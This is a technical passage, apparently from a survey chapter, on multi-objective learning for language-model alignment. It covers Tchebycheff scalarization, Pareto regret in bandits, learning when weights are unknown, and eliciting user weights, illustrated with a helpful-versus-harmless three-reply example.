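The guarantee covers only deterministic policies and depends on a constant that Zhong and colleagues add to make all rewards positive. They acknowledge that a different constant may change the best policy. A very large one makes Nash welfare behave almost like a plain average, because proportional differences between the parties' values become tiny. The method also assumes that each party's comparisons are labelled and honest. Zhong and colleagues cite later work showing that parties can sometimes gain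 by misreporting their preferences under such rules.

### Measuring the distance from an ideal point

Tchebycheff scalarization starts from the best value that each objective could reach on its own, J_i*, and looks at how far the policy falls short. We choose the policy that minimises

max_i w_i (J_i* + ι − J_i(π)),

where ι is a very small positive number that keeps every shortfall above zero. Only the largest weighted shortfall counts.

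In the three-reply example, the ideal point is (1, 1). With weights (0.7, 0.3), the policy that gives A with probability x and B otherwise has weighted shortfalls of 0.7(1 − x) and 0.3x, if we ignore ι. Raising x reduces the first and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Both are 0.21 at x = 0.7, so the rule selects (0.7, 0.3). A weighted sum with the same weights selects (1, 0). Changing the Tchebycheff weights to (0.6, 0.4) moves the result to (0.6, 0.4), so a user can move smoothly along a flat face that a weighted sum would skip. The probabilities equal the weights only because A and B are mirror images.

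If the policy must be deterministic, C has a weighted shortfall of 0.55 times the larger weight, and the rule selects it whenever the weight on helpfulness is between about 0.36 and 0.64. No weighted sum could select C. Qiu and colleagues show that Tchebycheff scalarization can reach every Pareto optimal policy, whether or not policies may randomise.

However, some of the rule's solutions are only weakly Pareto optimal. With ι = 0.01 and weights (0.99, 0.01), the two earlier actions scoring (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7) both have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.0099, so the rule ranks them equally even though the second dominates the first. A unique solution must be Pareto optimal, but a learner may not know whether the solution it has found is unique.

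The smooth version replaces the maximum with

μ log Σ_i exp(w_i (J_i* + ι − J_i(π)) / μ),

which exceeds the true maximum by at most μ log m for m objectives. Every shortfall now contributes a little, so positive weights always give a Pareto optimal policy. The user can still steer, but the smoothing parameter μ shifts the result. With weights (0.7, 0.3), the smooth version selects a helpfulness of about 0.7 + 0.85μ, until μ reaches 0.35 and the policy gives A every time. Qiu and colleagues prove that the smooth version can also reach every Pareto optimal deterministic policy, provided μ is small enough.

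The table compares what each rule selects in the three-reply example when policies can randomise and the weights are (0.7, 0.3). It also shows which changes to the scale of a single reward never affect the choice.

| Rule | Value vector selected | Harmless change to one reward |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (p = 1) | (1, 0) | Adding a constant |
| Power mean, p = 0.5 | (0.84, 0.16) | None |
| Weighted Nash product (p = 0) | (0.70, 0.30) | Multiplying by a positive constant |
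| Power mean, p = −1 | (0.60, 0.40) | None |
| Worst-off objective | (0.50, 0.50) | None |
| Tchebycheff | (0.70, 0.30) | Adding a constant |
| Smooth Tchebycheff, μ = 0.1 | (0.78, 0.22) | Adding a constant |

The Tchebycheff rules have a practical advantage over Nash welfare for rewards fitted to comparisons, because they give results that don't depend on the rewards' arbitrary zero point. The results do depend on the rewards' units, as those of a weighted sum do.

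### Learning a Tchebycheff compromise

The maximum in the Tchebycheff formula has sharp corners, which makes it difficult to minimise directly. Qiu and colleagues use the fact that the largest of several numbers equals their largest possible weighted average. With a second set of weights q, which are non-negative and sum to one, the problem becomes

min over π, max over q, of Σ_i q_i w_i (J_i* + ι − J_i(π)).

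The user fixes w, while the algorithm adjusts q. Since nobody knows the ideal values J_i* in advance, the algorithm also has to learn one auxiliary policy per objective to estimate them. Their algorithm, TchRL, repeats four steps:

1. It multiplies each q_i by exp(η w_i · estimated shortfall on objective i), where η is a step size, and rescales the results to sum to one. Weight therefore moves towards the objective that lags furthest behind.
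2. It updates each auxiliary policy to do as well as possible on its own objective.
3. It sets the main policy to the one that maximises the weighted sum with weights q_i w_i.
4. It runs all these policies and adds the results to its data.

Steps 2 and 3 use deliberately optimistic estimates. The algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action in each state, and the bonus shrinks roughly like one over the square root of the number of times the algorithm has tried that action there. A rarely tried action therefore looks attractive until there is enough evidence that it is poor.

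In the three-reply example, suppose the rewards are known. The algorithm starts with q = (0.5, 0.5), so the combined weights are 0.35 on helpfulness and 0.15 on harmlessness, and it gives A. A falls short by 1 on harmlessness and by 0 on helpfulness, so each round with A raises log(q_2/q_1) by 0.3η. Once q_2 exceeds 0.7, B has the larger weighted sum, and each round with B lowers log(q_2/q_1) by 0.7η. These changes cancel when the algorithm gives A 70% of the time. The algorithm maximizes an ordinary weighted sum in each round and reaches the compromise by changing the weights between rounds, much as the primal-dual learner met its limit on harm by adjusting a multiplier.

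Theorem 5.2 of Qiu and colleagues bounds the error for a task with m objectives, S states, K actions and H steps per episode. After T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the Tchebycheff value of the returned policy exceeds the best possible value by at most a constant times

√(H⁴ S² K · log(mSKHT/δ) / T).

The error is therefore of order 1/√T. The smooth version learns q faster when μ is not too small, but its overall rate is the same because exploring the task still contributes an error of order 1/√T. Qiu and colleagues also give a variant that explores before anyone has chosen the weights.

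These bounds are for small problems in which the algorithm can keep a separate record for every state. Even with 10 steps, 100 states and 10 actions, H⁴S²K is a billion, and reaching an error of 0.1 would take on the order of 100 billion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Real performance may be much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The policy the theorem covers is also a mixture of all T policies. It picks one at random before each episode and follows it to the end, so a chat assistant built this way would have the drawbacks of the coin flip. Qiu and colleagues leave for future work a proof that the last policy converges on its own and an efficient algorithm for deterministic policies.

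### Average first or aggregate first?

A non-linear rule can give opposite verdicts depending on whether we apply it to average rewards or to the rewards of each reply, as we saw when we judged the coin flip between A and B by its lower score. Nash welfare does the same when we compare the coin flip with always giving C:

- If we average first, the coin flip scores √(0.5 · 0.5) = 0.5 and C scores 0.45.
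- If we aggregate each reply first, the coin flip scores ½√(1 · 0) + ½√(0 · 1) = 0 and C scores 0.45.

A weighted sum gives the same score whether we combine the objectives for each reply and then average over replies, or average each objective over replies and then combine them. A power mean with p below 1 is concave, so combining the objectives for each reply first can never give a higher score than averaging first.

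These are also the two ways to avoid the conclusion of Harsanyi's theorem. Averaging first satisfies ex-ante Pareto but violates the independence axiom, because a mix of A and B can rank above both. Aggregating each reply first keeps expected utility for the overall ranking but violates ex-ante Pareto, because C wins even though the coin flip has higher averages on both objectives. Someone who cares about what each user receives will probably prefer to aggregate each reply first.

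Combining each reply's rewards into one number, such as √(r_1 r_2), before averaging over replies also makes training easier. The combined number is an ordinary reward function, so the closed form for KL-penalised training applies. With a small β and a reference policy that assigns C a reasonable probability, the resulting policy almost always outputs C. If we average first, no such reward function exists in general, which is why TchRL has to keep changing its weights.

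Papers do not always distinguish between combining the rewards of each reply and combining average rewards. Xiong and Singh introduce the power mean as a combination of each reply's rewards, but their projection method applies it to averages. In their experiments, a baseline trained on the combined reward of each reply did poorly. They suggest this is because the baseline replaced negative rewards with zero, which removes the training signal. But they judged all the methods by their average rewards, so the baseline was also tested on a different goal from the one it was trained for.

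The objectives in Chakraborty et al., Zhong et al. and Qiu et al. all average over prompts first, so, like a limit on average harm, they protect a group or a goal only on average, not on each prompt.

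## What does regret measure when the reward is a vector?

With fixed weights, we can measure a learner's regret on the weighted sum, just as we would with a single objective. Pareto regret is the standard measure when there are no weights, but a learner can keep it very low while ignoring all but one of the objectives.

Most of the results concern the multi-armed bandit problem. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses one of K options, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. In a multi-objective bandit, the reward is a vector. For a chat model that repeatedly faces the same prompt, the arms could be the possible replies.

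### Weights chosen after the results are in

Let G_i(a) be the total reward that arm a would have earned on objective i over all T rounds, and let S_i be the total that the learner earned. With fixed weights w, the regret is

max_a Σ_i w_i (G_i(a) − S_i).

Pareto regret replaces the weighted sum with the smallest of the shortfalls and counts a negative result as zero:

max(0, max_a min_i (G_i(a) − S_i)).

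If an arm would have earned 30 more points of helpfulness and 12 more of harmlessness than the learner did, the learner's regret against it is 12. The regret would be zero if the arm had the same 30-point lead in helpfulness but earned one point less of harmlessness than the learner.

The smallest of several numbers equals their smallest possible weighted average, so we can also write Pareto regret as

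max(0, max_a min_w Σ_i w_i (G_i(a) − S_i)).

Qiu and colleagues prove the same equivalence for a single policy. Its Pareto suboptimality gap is the largest amount by which another policy beats it on every objective at once. In both cases, the minimum uses the weights that most favour the learner once the results are known, and these weights can differ for each alternative. Pareto regret is therefore never larger than the regret at any fixed weights, unless that regret is negative.

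A gap of zero is a weak guarantee. Qiu and colleagues prove that the policies with a zero gap are exactly the weakly Pareto optimal ones. In the earlier example, the action scoring (0.8, 0.2) has a gap of zero even though (0.8, 0.7) dominates it, because the two tie on the first objective. *The Role of Coordinates in Pareto Regret for Adversarial Multi-Objective Bandits* (Guan and Xu, 2026) points out that if all arms always earn the same reward on some objective, every learner has zero Pareto regret. A developer could accidentally cause this by, for example, adding a reward for correct spelling that every reply earns in full.

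### One hundred rounds

We add a fourth reply, D, to the three-reply example. It is a rambling answer that scores (0.2, 0.2). The table shows the reward several learners receive in 100 rounds and their regret. The last column compares each learner with every mix of the replies as well as every single reply.

| Learner | Total reward | Regret at weights (0.7, 0.3) | Pareto regret | Pareto regret against mixes |
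|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (100, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | (0, 100) | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | (45, 45) | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| A and B in turn | (50, 50) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Always D | (20, 20) | 50 | 25 | 30 |

Only the learner that always gives D has any Pareto regret against single replies. No sequence of A, B and C can have any. A and B each earn nothing on one objective, so neither can finish ahead of the learner on both. C could do so only if the learner's two totals added up to less than 90, but every round with A, B or C adds at least 0.9 to that sum.

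Always giving C is still worse than an even mix of A and B, which would have earned (50, 50) instead of (45, 45). Pareto regret misses this loss of 5 points on each objective because an even mix is not one of the arms. If we allow mixes as alternatives, the minimax theorem lets us swap the order of the maximum and the minimum:

max(0, min_w max_a Σ_i w_i (G_i(a) − S_i)).

The weights are still chosen in the learner's favour, but the same weights now apply to every alternative. Pareto regret against mixes is therefore the smallest regret the learner has at any fixed weights. For the learner that always gives C, equal weights are the most favourable, and there it earns 45 while the best reply earns 50. The learner that always gives A has no regret at weights (1, 0), so its Pareto regret is still zero.

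### From fixed averages to adversarial rewards

*Designing multi-objective multi-armed bandits algorithms* (Drugan and Nowé, 2013) introduced Pareto regret for stochastic bandits, in which each arm has a fixed average reward vector. This version sums the chosen arm's gap over all rounds. Like TchRL, the paper's Pareto UCB1 algorithm uses optimistic estimates, which favour rarely tried arms. In each round it chooses at random among the arms whose optimistic estimates are not dominated by any other arm's.

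They prove that the expected Pareto regret after T rounds is at most a sum over the dominated arms, in which an arm with gap Δ contributes about

8 log(T · (mP)^(1/4)) / Δ,

where m is the number of objectives and P the number of Pareto optimal arms. In the example, only D is dominated, and its gap is 0.25. The bound is about 310 after 10,000 rounds, whereas always giving D would cost 2,500. Each further tenfold increase in T adds about 74.

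This definition needs fixed average rewards, which a deployed system may not have because its mix of users changes, and so does what they want from the same prompt. In an adversarial bandit, the rewards can follow any pattern. Xu and Klabjan (2023) first defined Pareto regret for this setting in *Pareto Regret Analyses in Multi-objective Multi-armed Bandit*, by comparing total rewards at the end instead of adding up the gaps from each round.

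The two versions can give different results. Suppose a learner gives A in 80 rounds and D in 20. Adding up the gaps gives a regret of 20 · 0.25 = 5. The learner's total is (84, 4), and neither A, with (100, 0), nor C, with (45, 45), is higher on both objectives. Comparing totals therefore gives a regret of zero, because the helpful replies make up for the poor ones.

Xu and Klabjan proved that Pareto regret is at most the ordinary regret on any one objective, since the smallest shortfall cannot exceed the shortfall on that objective. Running an existing single-objective algorithm on any one of the objectives therefore bounds Pareto regret too. If we know in advance whether the rewards are stochastic or adversarial, we can choose an algorithm whose bound is of order log T in the stochastic case or roughly √T in the adversarial case. Xu and Klabjan also showed that no algorithm can do better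 in general, apart from logarithmic factors. Pareto UCB1 has no such guarantee for adversarial rewards, because an attacker who changes the rewards by a total of only order log T can make its regret grow in proportion to T.

Guan and Xu corrected a flaw in the adversarial definition. Xu and Klabjan had defined regret as the smallest amount that, added to all of the learner's totals, makes them incomparable with every vector on the frontier. Two vectors are incomparable if each is strictly better on some objective. If C and D were the only replies, a learner that always gave D would have totals of (20, 20) against C's (45, 45), and adding the same amount to both of the learner's totals would never make the vectors incomparable. In other cases, suitable amounts exist but there is no smallest one. The frontier can also be empty, because two arms with identical totals exclude each other. The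 formula with max and min that Guan and Xu use gives a value in all these cases.

### Why a nearly perfect arm does not help

Guan and Xu then ask how large Pareto regret has to be. Define an arm's loss in each round as one minus its reward, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let L be the smallest total loss that any arm has on any objective. An L of zero means that some arm earns the full reward on some objective in every round. Guan and Xu prove that, with at least two objectives, four arms and six rounds, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order

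min{T − L, √(K(T − L))}.

With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constant factors, this is 316 if L = 0, 100 if L = 9,000 and 5 if L = 9,995. So the regret is largest when there is a perfect arm. With a single objective we would expect the opposite, because the learner can easily identify a nearly perfect arm by dropping any arm that keeps losing points.

Part of the explanation is that T − L is the largest total that any arm earns on any objective. If L is close to T, all arms earn almost nothing, so the learner can miss little reward. The other part is that the learner doesn't know which objective has the nearly perfect arm. Guan and Xu show why this matters with a difficult case for two objectives. At first, half of the arms earn (1, 0) and the other half earn (0, 1). A coin flip selects one of these halves in advance. After an opening phase of order √(KT) rounds, the arms in the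 selected half still earn the full reward on their good objective. On the other objective they now earn 0 or 1 at random, and one hidden arm does slightly better than the rest.

During the opening phase, the learner can't tell which half the coin flip selected. Each time it plays an arm from the wrong half, it loses a point on the perfect objective. It can never win that point back, because the arms in the right half earn the maximum in every later round. Meanwhile, it needs many trials to find the hidden arm. There is a fixed chance, however small, that the hidden arm ends up ahead on both objectives by order √(KT). If the learner knew which objective was perfect, it could drop each arm at its first loss on that objective, and its regret would be at most K − 1.

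A learner can achieve the same rate without finding the easy objective. Guan and Xu run a single-objective algorithm called Poly-INF on one objective, chosen before the first round, and restart it on a larger scale whenever its accumulated reward reaches the current scale. The expected Pareto regret is then at most 100 times the rate above, or 10 times if the learner knows L. The factor of 100 matters in practice because, with 10 arms and L = 0, the bound is below T only when T exceeds 100,000. The proof assumes that the adversary fixes all rewards before the first round, so it doesn't cover users who react to the model's earlier replies.

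If the learner can see the rewards of all arms after each round, the √K factor in the regret bound becomes √(log K). This case may be more relevant to training with a reward model, which can score replies the policy did not choose.

### A guarantee that needs only one objective

The number of objectives does not appear in Guan and Xu's rate because their algorithm uses only one of the scores. Alignment developers may want to score dozens of qualities, but the algorithm would ignore all but one. If we choose helpfulness, it learns to give A in the three-reply example, and its guarantee is the same whether A is harmless or helps someone build a bomb. Xu and Klabjan suggest that a recommendation system might choose the click rate as its score.

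Adding objectives cannot increase Pareto regret, because the minimum then runs over more numbers. If a developer added twenty safety scores to a log of past conversations, the Pareto regret would stay the same or fall. Low Pareto regret therefore doesn't show that a learner took safety into account. High Pareto regret is more informative, because it means one fixed alternative would have been better on every objective.

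In the stochastic setting, the fastest algorithms may settle on one objective and stop learning about the others. Guan and Xu (2026), in *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?*, measure how far the best arm on each objective is ahead of the second best, and call the largest of these leads g. Their algorithm explores until it is confident that one arm is the best on some objective, then chooses that arm in every remaining round. Its Pareto regret is of order K log T / g. If the lead is 0.001 on one objective and 1 on another, g is 1, so the easier objective determines the rate. In our example, the algorithm would settle on A or B permanently.

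Guan and Xu tested their algorithm on data from Spotify, with music genres as arms and six objectives such as popularity and danceability. In one group of tests, its Pareto regret after a million rounds was 0.69, compared with 1,198 for a method that alternates between several sets of weights. They also measured how far the worst objective fell short of the best level that any single arm could give it, which was about 223,000 points for their algorithm and about 125,000 for the other method. Across six groups of tests on data from Spotify and a video dataset, their algorithm was the best on both measures in three, so ignoring the other objectives doesn't always hurt them, although the theorem doesn't rule out that harm.

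Drugan and Nowé assumed that nobody can say in advance which Pareto optimal arm is better, and treated all of them as equally important. Pareto regret is a reasonable measure under that assumption, but it is a poor fit for a chat assistant, because most people would rank the partial answer, the full answer and the refusal differently on a question about explosives. *Online Learning with Primary and Secondary Losses* (2020) similarly rejects the frontier as a learning goal because it includes solutions that do well only on the secondary objective.

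### Asking for more than low Pareto regret

One way to raise the standard is to compare the learner against mixes, which reveals the 5 points lost by always giving C. *Thompson Sampling for Multi-Objective Linear Contextual Bandit* (Park, Ann and Oh, 2025) moves in this direction with an algorithm that chooses arms from an "effective Pareto front", which accounts for repeated choices over time. However, any learner with low regret on one objective also has low regret against mixes, so a learner can still meet this standard by optimizing helpfulness alone.

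In *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi, 2026), the learner's goal is to find every Pareto optimal arm. Its example has arms scoring (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), almost the same as our A, B and C. A learner can have zero Pareto regret while ignoring the third arm. But if a developer later requires at least 0.3 on both objectives, only the third arm qualifies. Measuring regret against mixes of arms would discourage the learner from choosing it, so the two proposals conflict. Which one is right depends on whether the requirement applies to the average over replies or to each reply.

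Elahi and colleagues also count how often the learner chooses a dominated arm, however small the gap. If a learner always chose (0.8, 0.2) when (0.8, 0.7) was available, its count after 100 rounds would be 100, although its Pareto regret would be zero. Their algorithm samples one set of average rewards that is plausible given the data so far, works out which arms would be Pareto optimal under those rewards, and chooses one of them at random. Occasionally it chooses at random from all the arms instead. The expected count grows like √T, provided that the arms' rewards continue to distinguish the plausible Pareto sets. If the differences fade too quickly, the count can be large for every algorithm.

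Finding all the Pareto optimal arms doesn't determine how often to use each, so Drugan and Nowé measured the variance in how often an algorithm chooses them. *Balanced Sampling in Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits* (Xu, 2026) measures the KL divergence from equal use of all the Pareto optimal arms to the learner's actual choices. With two such arms, an even split scores 0 and a 99-to-1 split scores about 1.6. Xu's algorithm reduces the expected score at a rate of log T / T, as long as small changes in the average rewards don't change which arms are Pareto optimal.

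The result of equal use depends on how we list the options, though. With A, B and C, the average reward per round is about (0.48, 0.48). If we add a reworded copy of A, the average becomes (0.61, 0.36), although the model can't do anything new. *Top-k Pareto Bandits* (Gutowski, Chhel and colleagues, 2026) instead has the learner choose several arms in each round and scores the set by its hypervolume, the size of the region that the chosen arms dominate. A copy of A adds nothing to this region. But we have to choose a lower corner for the region, and with (0, 0), C covers an area of 0.2025 while A and B cover none.

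Low regret on each objective separately is impossible when the objectives conflict. In the three-reply example, the best reply for each objective earns 100 points on that objective, while the learner's two totals add up to at most 100, so it must fall short by at least 50 on one of them. Low regret on both becomes achievable if we rank the objectives. In *Multi-objective Contextual Multi-armed Bandit with a Dominant Objective* (2017), the first objective takes priority and the second decides between arms that are equally good on the first. The average regret of the paper's algorithm goes to zero on both. With other settings, the algorithm would achieve the best possible rate for Pareto regret, up to a logarithmic factor, but its regret on the second objective would grow in proportion to T.

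Other benchmarks score the balance between the objectives directly. *Multi-objective Bandits* (2017) uses the generalized Gini index, which gives more weight to whichever objective is doing worse. If the worse objective counts for two thirds, always giving A scores 0.33, always giving C scores 0.45, and alternating between A and B scores 0.5 because the index applies to average rewards. *Blending Controllers via Multi-Objective Bandits* (2020) adds up the largest loss on any objective in each round. Over 100 rounds, the total loss is 55 for always giving C, and 100 for either always giving A or alternating between A and B.

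Both benchmarks give a learner an incentive to consider harmlessness, but only because someone has already decided how to balance it against helpfulness. A developer who doesn't want to commit to one balance can instead require low regret for any weights users choose later, or require average rewards to end up in an acceptable region.

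## What can be guaranteed when the weights are unknown or keep changing?

Users of the same model may weight helpfulness and harmlessness differently, and a developer usually can't know those weights in advance. The guarantees a learner can offer depend on whether it receives the weights at the start of each round, receives them only after it has finished exploring, or never learns them exactly.

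### New weights in every round

Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, study a learner that receives new weights at the start of every episode. Their example is a self-driving car, where some passengers prefer a steady ride and others fast acceleration. An adversary may choose the weights, so the guarantee has to hold for any sequence of them. The learner is given the d reward functions, each with values between 0 and 1 per step, but not a model of how its actions change the state of the world.

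If w_k is the weight vector in episode k, π_k the learner's policy and w · J the weighted sum, the regret after K episodes is

Σ_k [max_π w_k · J(π) − w_k · J(π_k)].

The benchmark is the best policy for each episode's weights, so it changes from one episode to the next. This is much more demanding than the usual benchmark of one fixed policy. Suppose that in the three-reply example the weights alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1) for 100 rounds. The best reply in each round earns 1, for a total of 100. A learner that always gives A earns 50, the same as the best fixed policy, so it has no regret against that policy but a regret of 50 by Wu and colleagues' measure.

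Their algorithm, MO-UCBVI, repeats five steps:

1. It counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and uses these frequencies as its estimate of how the world behaves.
2. Like TchRL, it gives every action in every state a bonus, in this case proportional to H · √(min{d, S} / N), where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and N the number of times it has tried that action there.
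3. It receives the weights and combines the known rewards into a weighted sum.
4. Working backwards from the last step, it values each action at its weighted reward, plus the bonus, plus the estimated value of what follows, up to a maximum of H.
5. It runs the episode, always taking the action with the highest value, and adds what it observes to the counts.

The first two steps don't involve the weights, so what the learner finds out while serving one user also helps it serve the next. The bonus is large enough that, with high probability, the learner never underestimates the best achievable value for any weights. Its regret in an episode is then at most about the total bonus along its path. The bonuses shrink as the counts rise, and their sum over K episodes grows only like √K.

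The factor min{d, S} arises because the guarantee must hold for all possible weights at once. Wu and colleagues prove this by covering the set of weights with a fine grid, and the logarithm of the number of grid points grows in proportion to d. The factor stops growing at S because the estimates are by then accurate enough for any reward function.

With A actions per state and enough episodes, a refined version of the algorithm has a regret of at most order

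√(min{d, S} · H² · S · A · K),

ignoring logarithms. Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order. For any algorithm, there are tasks and sequences of weights that cause at least this much regret, up to a constant. With 3 objectives, 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, the formula gives about 122,000 in total, or 0.12 per episode out of a possible 10. With a single objective it gives 0.07. If the constants are similar, serving an unpredictable sequence of users costs less than twice as much as serving one user with known tastes.

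The result also covers non-linear rules if they combine the rewards at each step and don't change abruptly with the weights. It therefore doesn't apply to Nash welfare or Tchebycheff scalarization of average rewards.

The bound is too large to be useful for a language model. If every possible beginning of a reply is a state and the vocabulary is the same as before, S · A is about 10^47 for replies of ten tokens. The bound on the loss per episode then stays above 10, the maximum possible loss, until about 3 · 10^47 episodes have passed. The lower bound applies to tasks in which experience in one state gives no information about another. A neural network treats similar prompts similarly, so the lower bound doesn't show that the task is hopeless. The assumptions also fit text badly, because a model writing a reply knows exactly what state each token leads to (the text so far plus that token),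 while developers have to learn the rewards from people.

### Exploring before anyone has chosen the weights

Developers often have to finish training before the users arrive. Wu and colleagues call this preference-free exploration. The learner first explores without weights, then has to produce a good policy for whatever weights someone chooses, without collecting more data.

Their method runs MO-UCBVI with every weight set to zero and a larger bonus. The learner then maximises only the bonus, so it favours the actions it has tried least. When weights arrive, it uses the stored data to work out which policy it would have followed with those weights at each point of the exploration, and returns one of these policies at random.

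With high probability, the expected shortfall is at most ε for all weights at once if the number of exploration episodes is of order

min{d, S} · H³ · S · A / ε².

With the same numbers as before and ε = 0.1, this is 15 million episodes. The lower bound has H² instead of H³, which gives 1.5 million, and Wu and colleagues leave the gap open. Preparing for any reward function, instead of only weighted sums of three known ones, would replace the factor of 3 with 10 and take 50 million episodes. Knowing which objectives might matter therefore saves a good deal of exploration, even when their weights are unknown.

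Qiu and colleagues give a similar method for Tchebycheff scalarization. The rewards aren't known in advance, so the learner tries actions whose rewards or consequences are uncertain. It records the rewards it receives but doesn't use them to decide what to explore. Once it has the weights, it runs updates like those of TchRL on the stored data. It needs on the order of H⁶S²A/ε² exploration episodes, or 50 billion with the numbers above. This is H² times the bound for running TchRL with one set of weights. Going by the bounds alone, exploring once takes fewer episodes than rerunning TchRL for each set of weights only if people will want more than about 100 different sets.

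Developers of language models can do something similar by sampling many replies and storing their scores on every objective, as Wang and colleagues did with 2,000 replies for MAP. However, these are mostly replies the reference model already tends to produce, whereas preference-free exploration is designed to seek out what the learner hasn't tried.

### Choosing a policy when the weights stay uncertain

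Suppose we know only that the true weights lie somewhere in a set W, and we have to commit to one policy. Its maximum regret is

max over w in W of [max_π′ w · J(π′) − w · J(π)],

which is the most we could lose, compared with the best policy for the true weights. The minimax-regret rule chooses the policy that makes this number smallest. The table gives the maximum regret of several policies in the three-reply example, where w is the weight on helpfulness.

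| Policy | w from 0 to 1 | w from 0.4 to 0.6 | w from 0.4 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Always C | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Even mix of A and B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 75% A, 25% B | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

An even mix of A and B earns 0.5 whatever the weights are, while the best reply earns the larger of w and 1 − w. The mix can fall short of the best reply by up to 0.5 if any weight is possible, but by at most 0.1 if w lies between 0.4 and 0.6. No policy has a smaller worst-case shortfall in either case. If w could be as high as 0.8, we should shift the mix towards A.

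If we rule out randomising, C has the smallest maximum regret in the first two columns. No weights give C, the partial answer, the highest weighted sum, but by maximum regret it is the best single reply for someone who is sufficiently unsure of the weights. If we instead averaged over the weights, treating every w from 0 to 1 as equally likely, we would not choose C, because its average weighted sum is 0.45, compared with 0.5 for A and for B.

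We also don't always need to know the weights precisely. If we know that w is above 0.5, always giving A has no regret, so asking more about the weights would waste time.

### Training for a set of replies

There is less need to hedge if, as Gans proposes, the system generates several replies and chooses among them once the weights are known. In the example, a set containing A and B then has no regret at any weights. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, train language models to produce such sets. Their method, VPO, gives a set of replies the reward

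average over random w of [the largest w · r(y) among the replies y in the set],

where r(y) is the vector of a reply's scores and all weight vectors are equally likely. A alone earns 0.5, and so do two copies of A. A and C together earn 0.60, and A and B earn 0.75. Adding C to A and B leaves the reward at 0.75, because C is never the best of the three. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the set is large enough, the best set contains a best reply for every weighting, and unsupported replies like C are never necessary.

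In the experiments, the model writes three replies in sequence, so it can make later ones different from earlier ones. The training algorithm, GRPO, then gives the whole sequence the reward of the set. MuSiQue tests whether a model can combine facts from several paragraphs. One score measures the final answer, and the others measure whether the model cites the right paragraphs. The best of 30 candidate answers had an average weighted score of 0.83 after VPO and 0.73 after ordinary GRPO. A method that trains directly for the best of several candidates under fixed weights reached 0.80, and did slightly better than VPO with only three candidates. On a maze task with 30 candidates, VPO scored 0.59 and GRPO 0.43, but the untrained model scored 0.71.

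These scores all use one known set of weights, because Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues want diversity mainly to search for better answers. They report less about random weights, which matter more here. Under random weights on MuSiQue, the best of three candidates scored 0.856 with VPO and 0.830 with GRPO. GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, reached 0.850 when it generated three times as many samples in training, so VPO's advantage is small.

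VPO also helps only when the rewards disagree. On UltraFeedback, a chat dataset, the five rewards rose and fell almost together, and VPO did no better than ordinary training. Rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness may well conflict more, but the experiments don't include such a pair.

VPO's objective is an average over weights, so it gives no guarantee for the worst case. If there are more supported replies than the set can hold, training may leave out one that is best only for a narrow range of weights. A user whose weights fall in that range could then get a much worse reply.

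### Asking people for their weights

If people answer reliably and judge by a weighted sum, a few questions are enough to estimate their weights. Suppose a user puts weight w on the first of two objectives and 1 − w on the second, and we ask them to choose between outcomes that score (t, 0) and (0, 1 − t). The first has the larger weighted sum exactly when w is above 1 − t, so we can test whether w is above any threshold by choosing t. If each question halves the remaining range, seven questions locate w to within 0.01. With d objectives, the number of questions has to grow at least like d · log(1/ε) for an error of ε.

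Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Comparative Feedback*, propose learning a user's weights by having the user compare policies. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, tried a similar approach on a real problem with six objectives, the allocation of donor hearts in the United States. They asked people to compare the results of whole allocation systems rather than decide which of two patients should get a heart. In one question, one system gained more years of life per donor and had fewer deaths on the waiting list than the other, but gave fewer transplants to socio-economically disadvantaged patients.

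Each answer rules out some of the possible weights. For up to 30 questions, the algorithm picks two outcomes that would be equally good at the centre of the remaining region, so either answer rules out the weights on one side of the centre. If the region is still too large, a slower method with a proven limit on the expected number of questions takes over. Zilberstein and colleagues assume linear preferences partly to keep the number of questions manageable. If preferences could take any form in which more of each objective is never worse, finding the best outcome even for two people could take a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

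The 26 participants, recruited through academic communities, answered about 40 questions each (range 17 to 74). The study excluded people who gave up early. Each participant then answered ten more questions, chosen at random, and the fitted weights predicted 76% of these answers. The figure was 80% when answers of "too close to call" were excluded. Most of the preferences that contradicted the weights involved near ties, and allowing a margin of 0.1 raised the figure to 94%.

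The contradictions might come from careless answers, or they might be a sign that people don't think in weighted sums. Zilberstein and colleagues tested the second possibility by giving language models the participants' answers and written explanations. For the 13 participants who wrote explanations, the language models predicted at most 79% of the answers, while the fitted weights predicted 82%. This is some support for linear weights, though from very few people.

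Participants gave an average weight of 0.37 to years of life gained and 0.28 to survival on the waiting list, but they disagreed a good deal, with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.20. Zilberstein and colleagues trained an allocation policy for the average weights and simulated it on historical records from 2019. It achieved 95% of the weighted score that perfect foresight would have allowed, compared with 66% for the existing US policy. But a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life achieved 92%, so the exact weights mattered little for the choices available in that simulation.

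### Low regret on one menu

An error in the weights may matter much more when the available replies change. Suppose a user's true weight on helpfulness is 0.9 and we estimate 0.55. If the model can give only replies A, B and C, we choose A under either weight, so the error causes no regret. Now suppose a better model can also give a partial answer that scores 0.6 on both objectives. Under the estimated weights, A scores 0.55 and the partial answer scores 0.6, so we switch to the partial answer. Under the true weights, A scores 0.9 and the partial answer still scores 0.6, so the same estimate now leads to a regret of 0.3.

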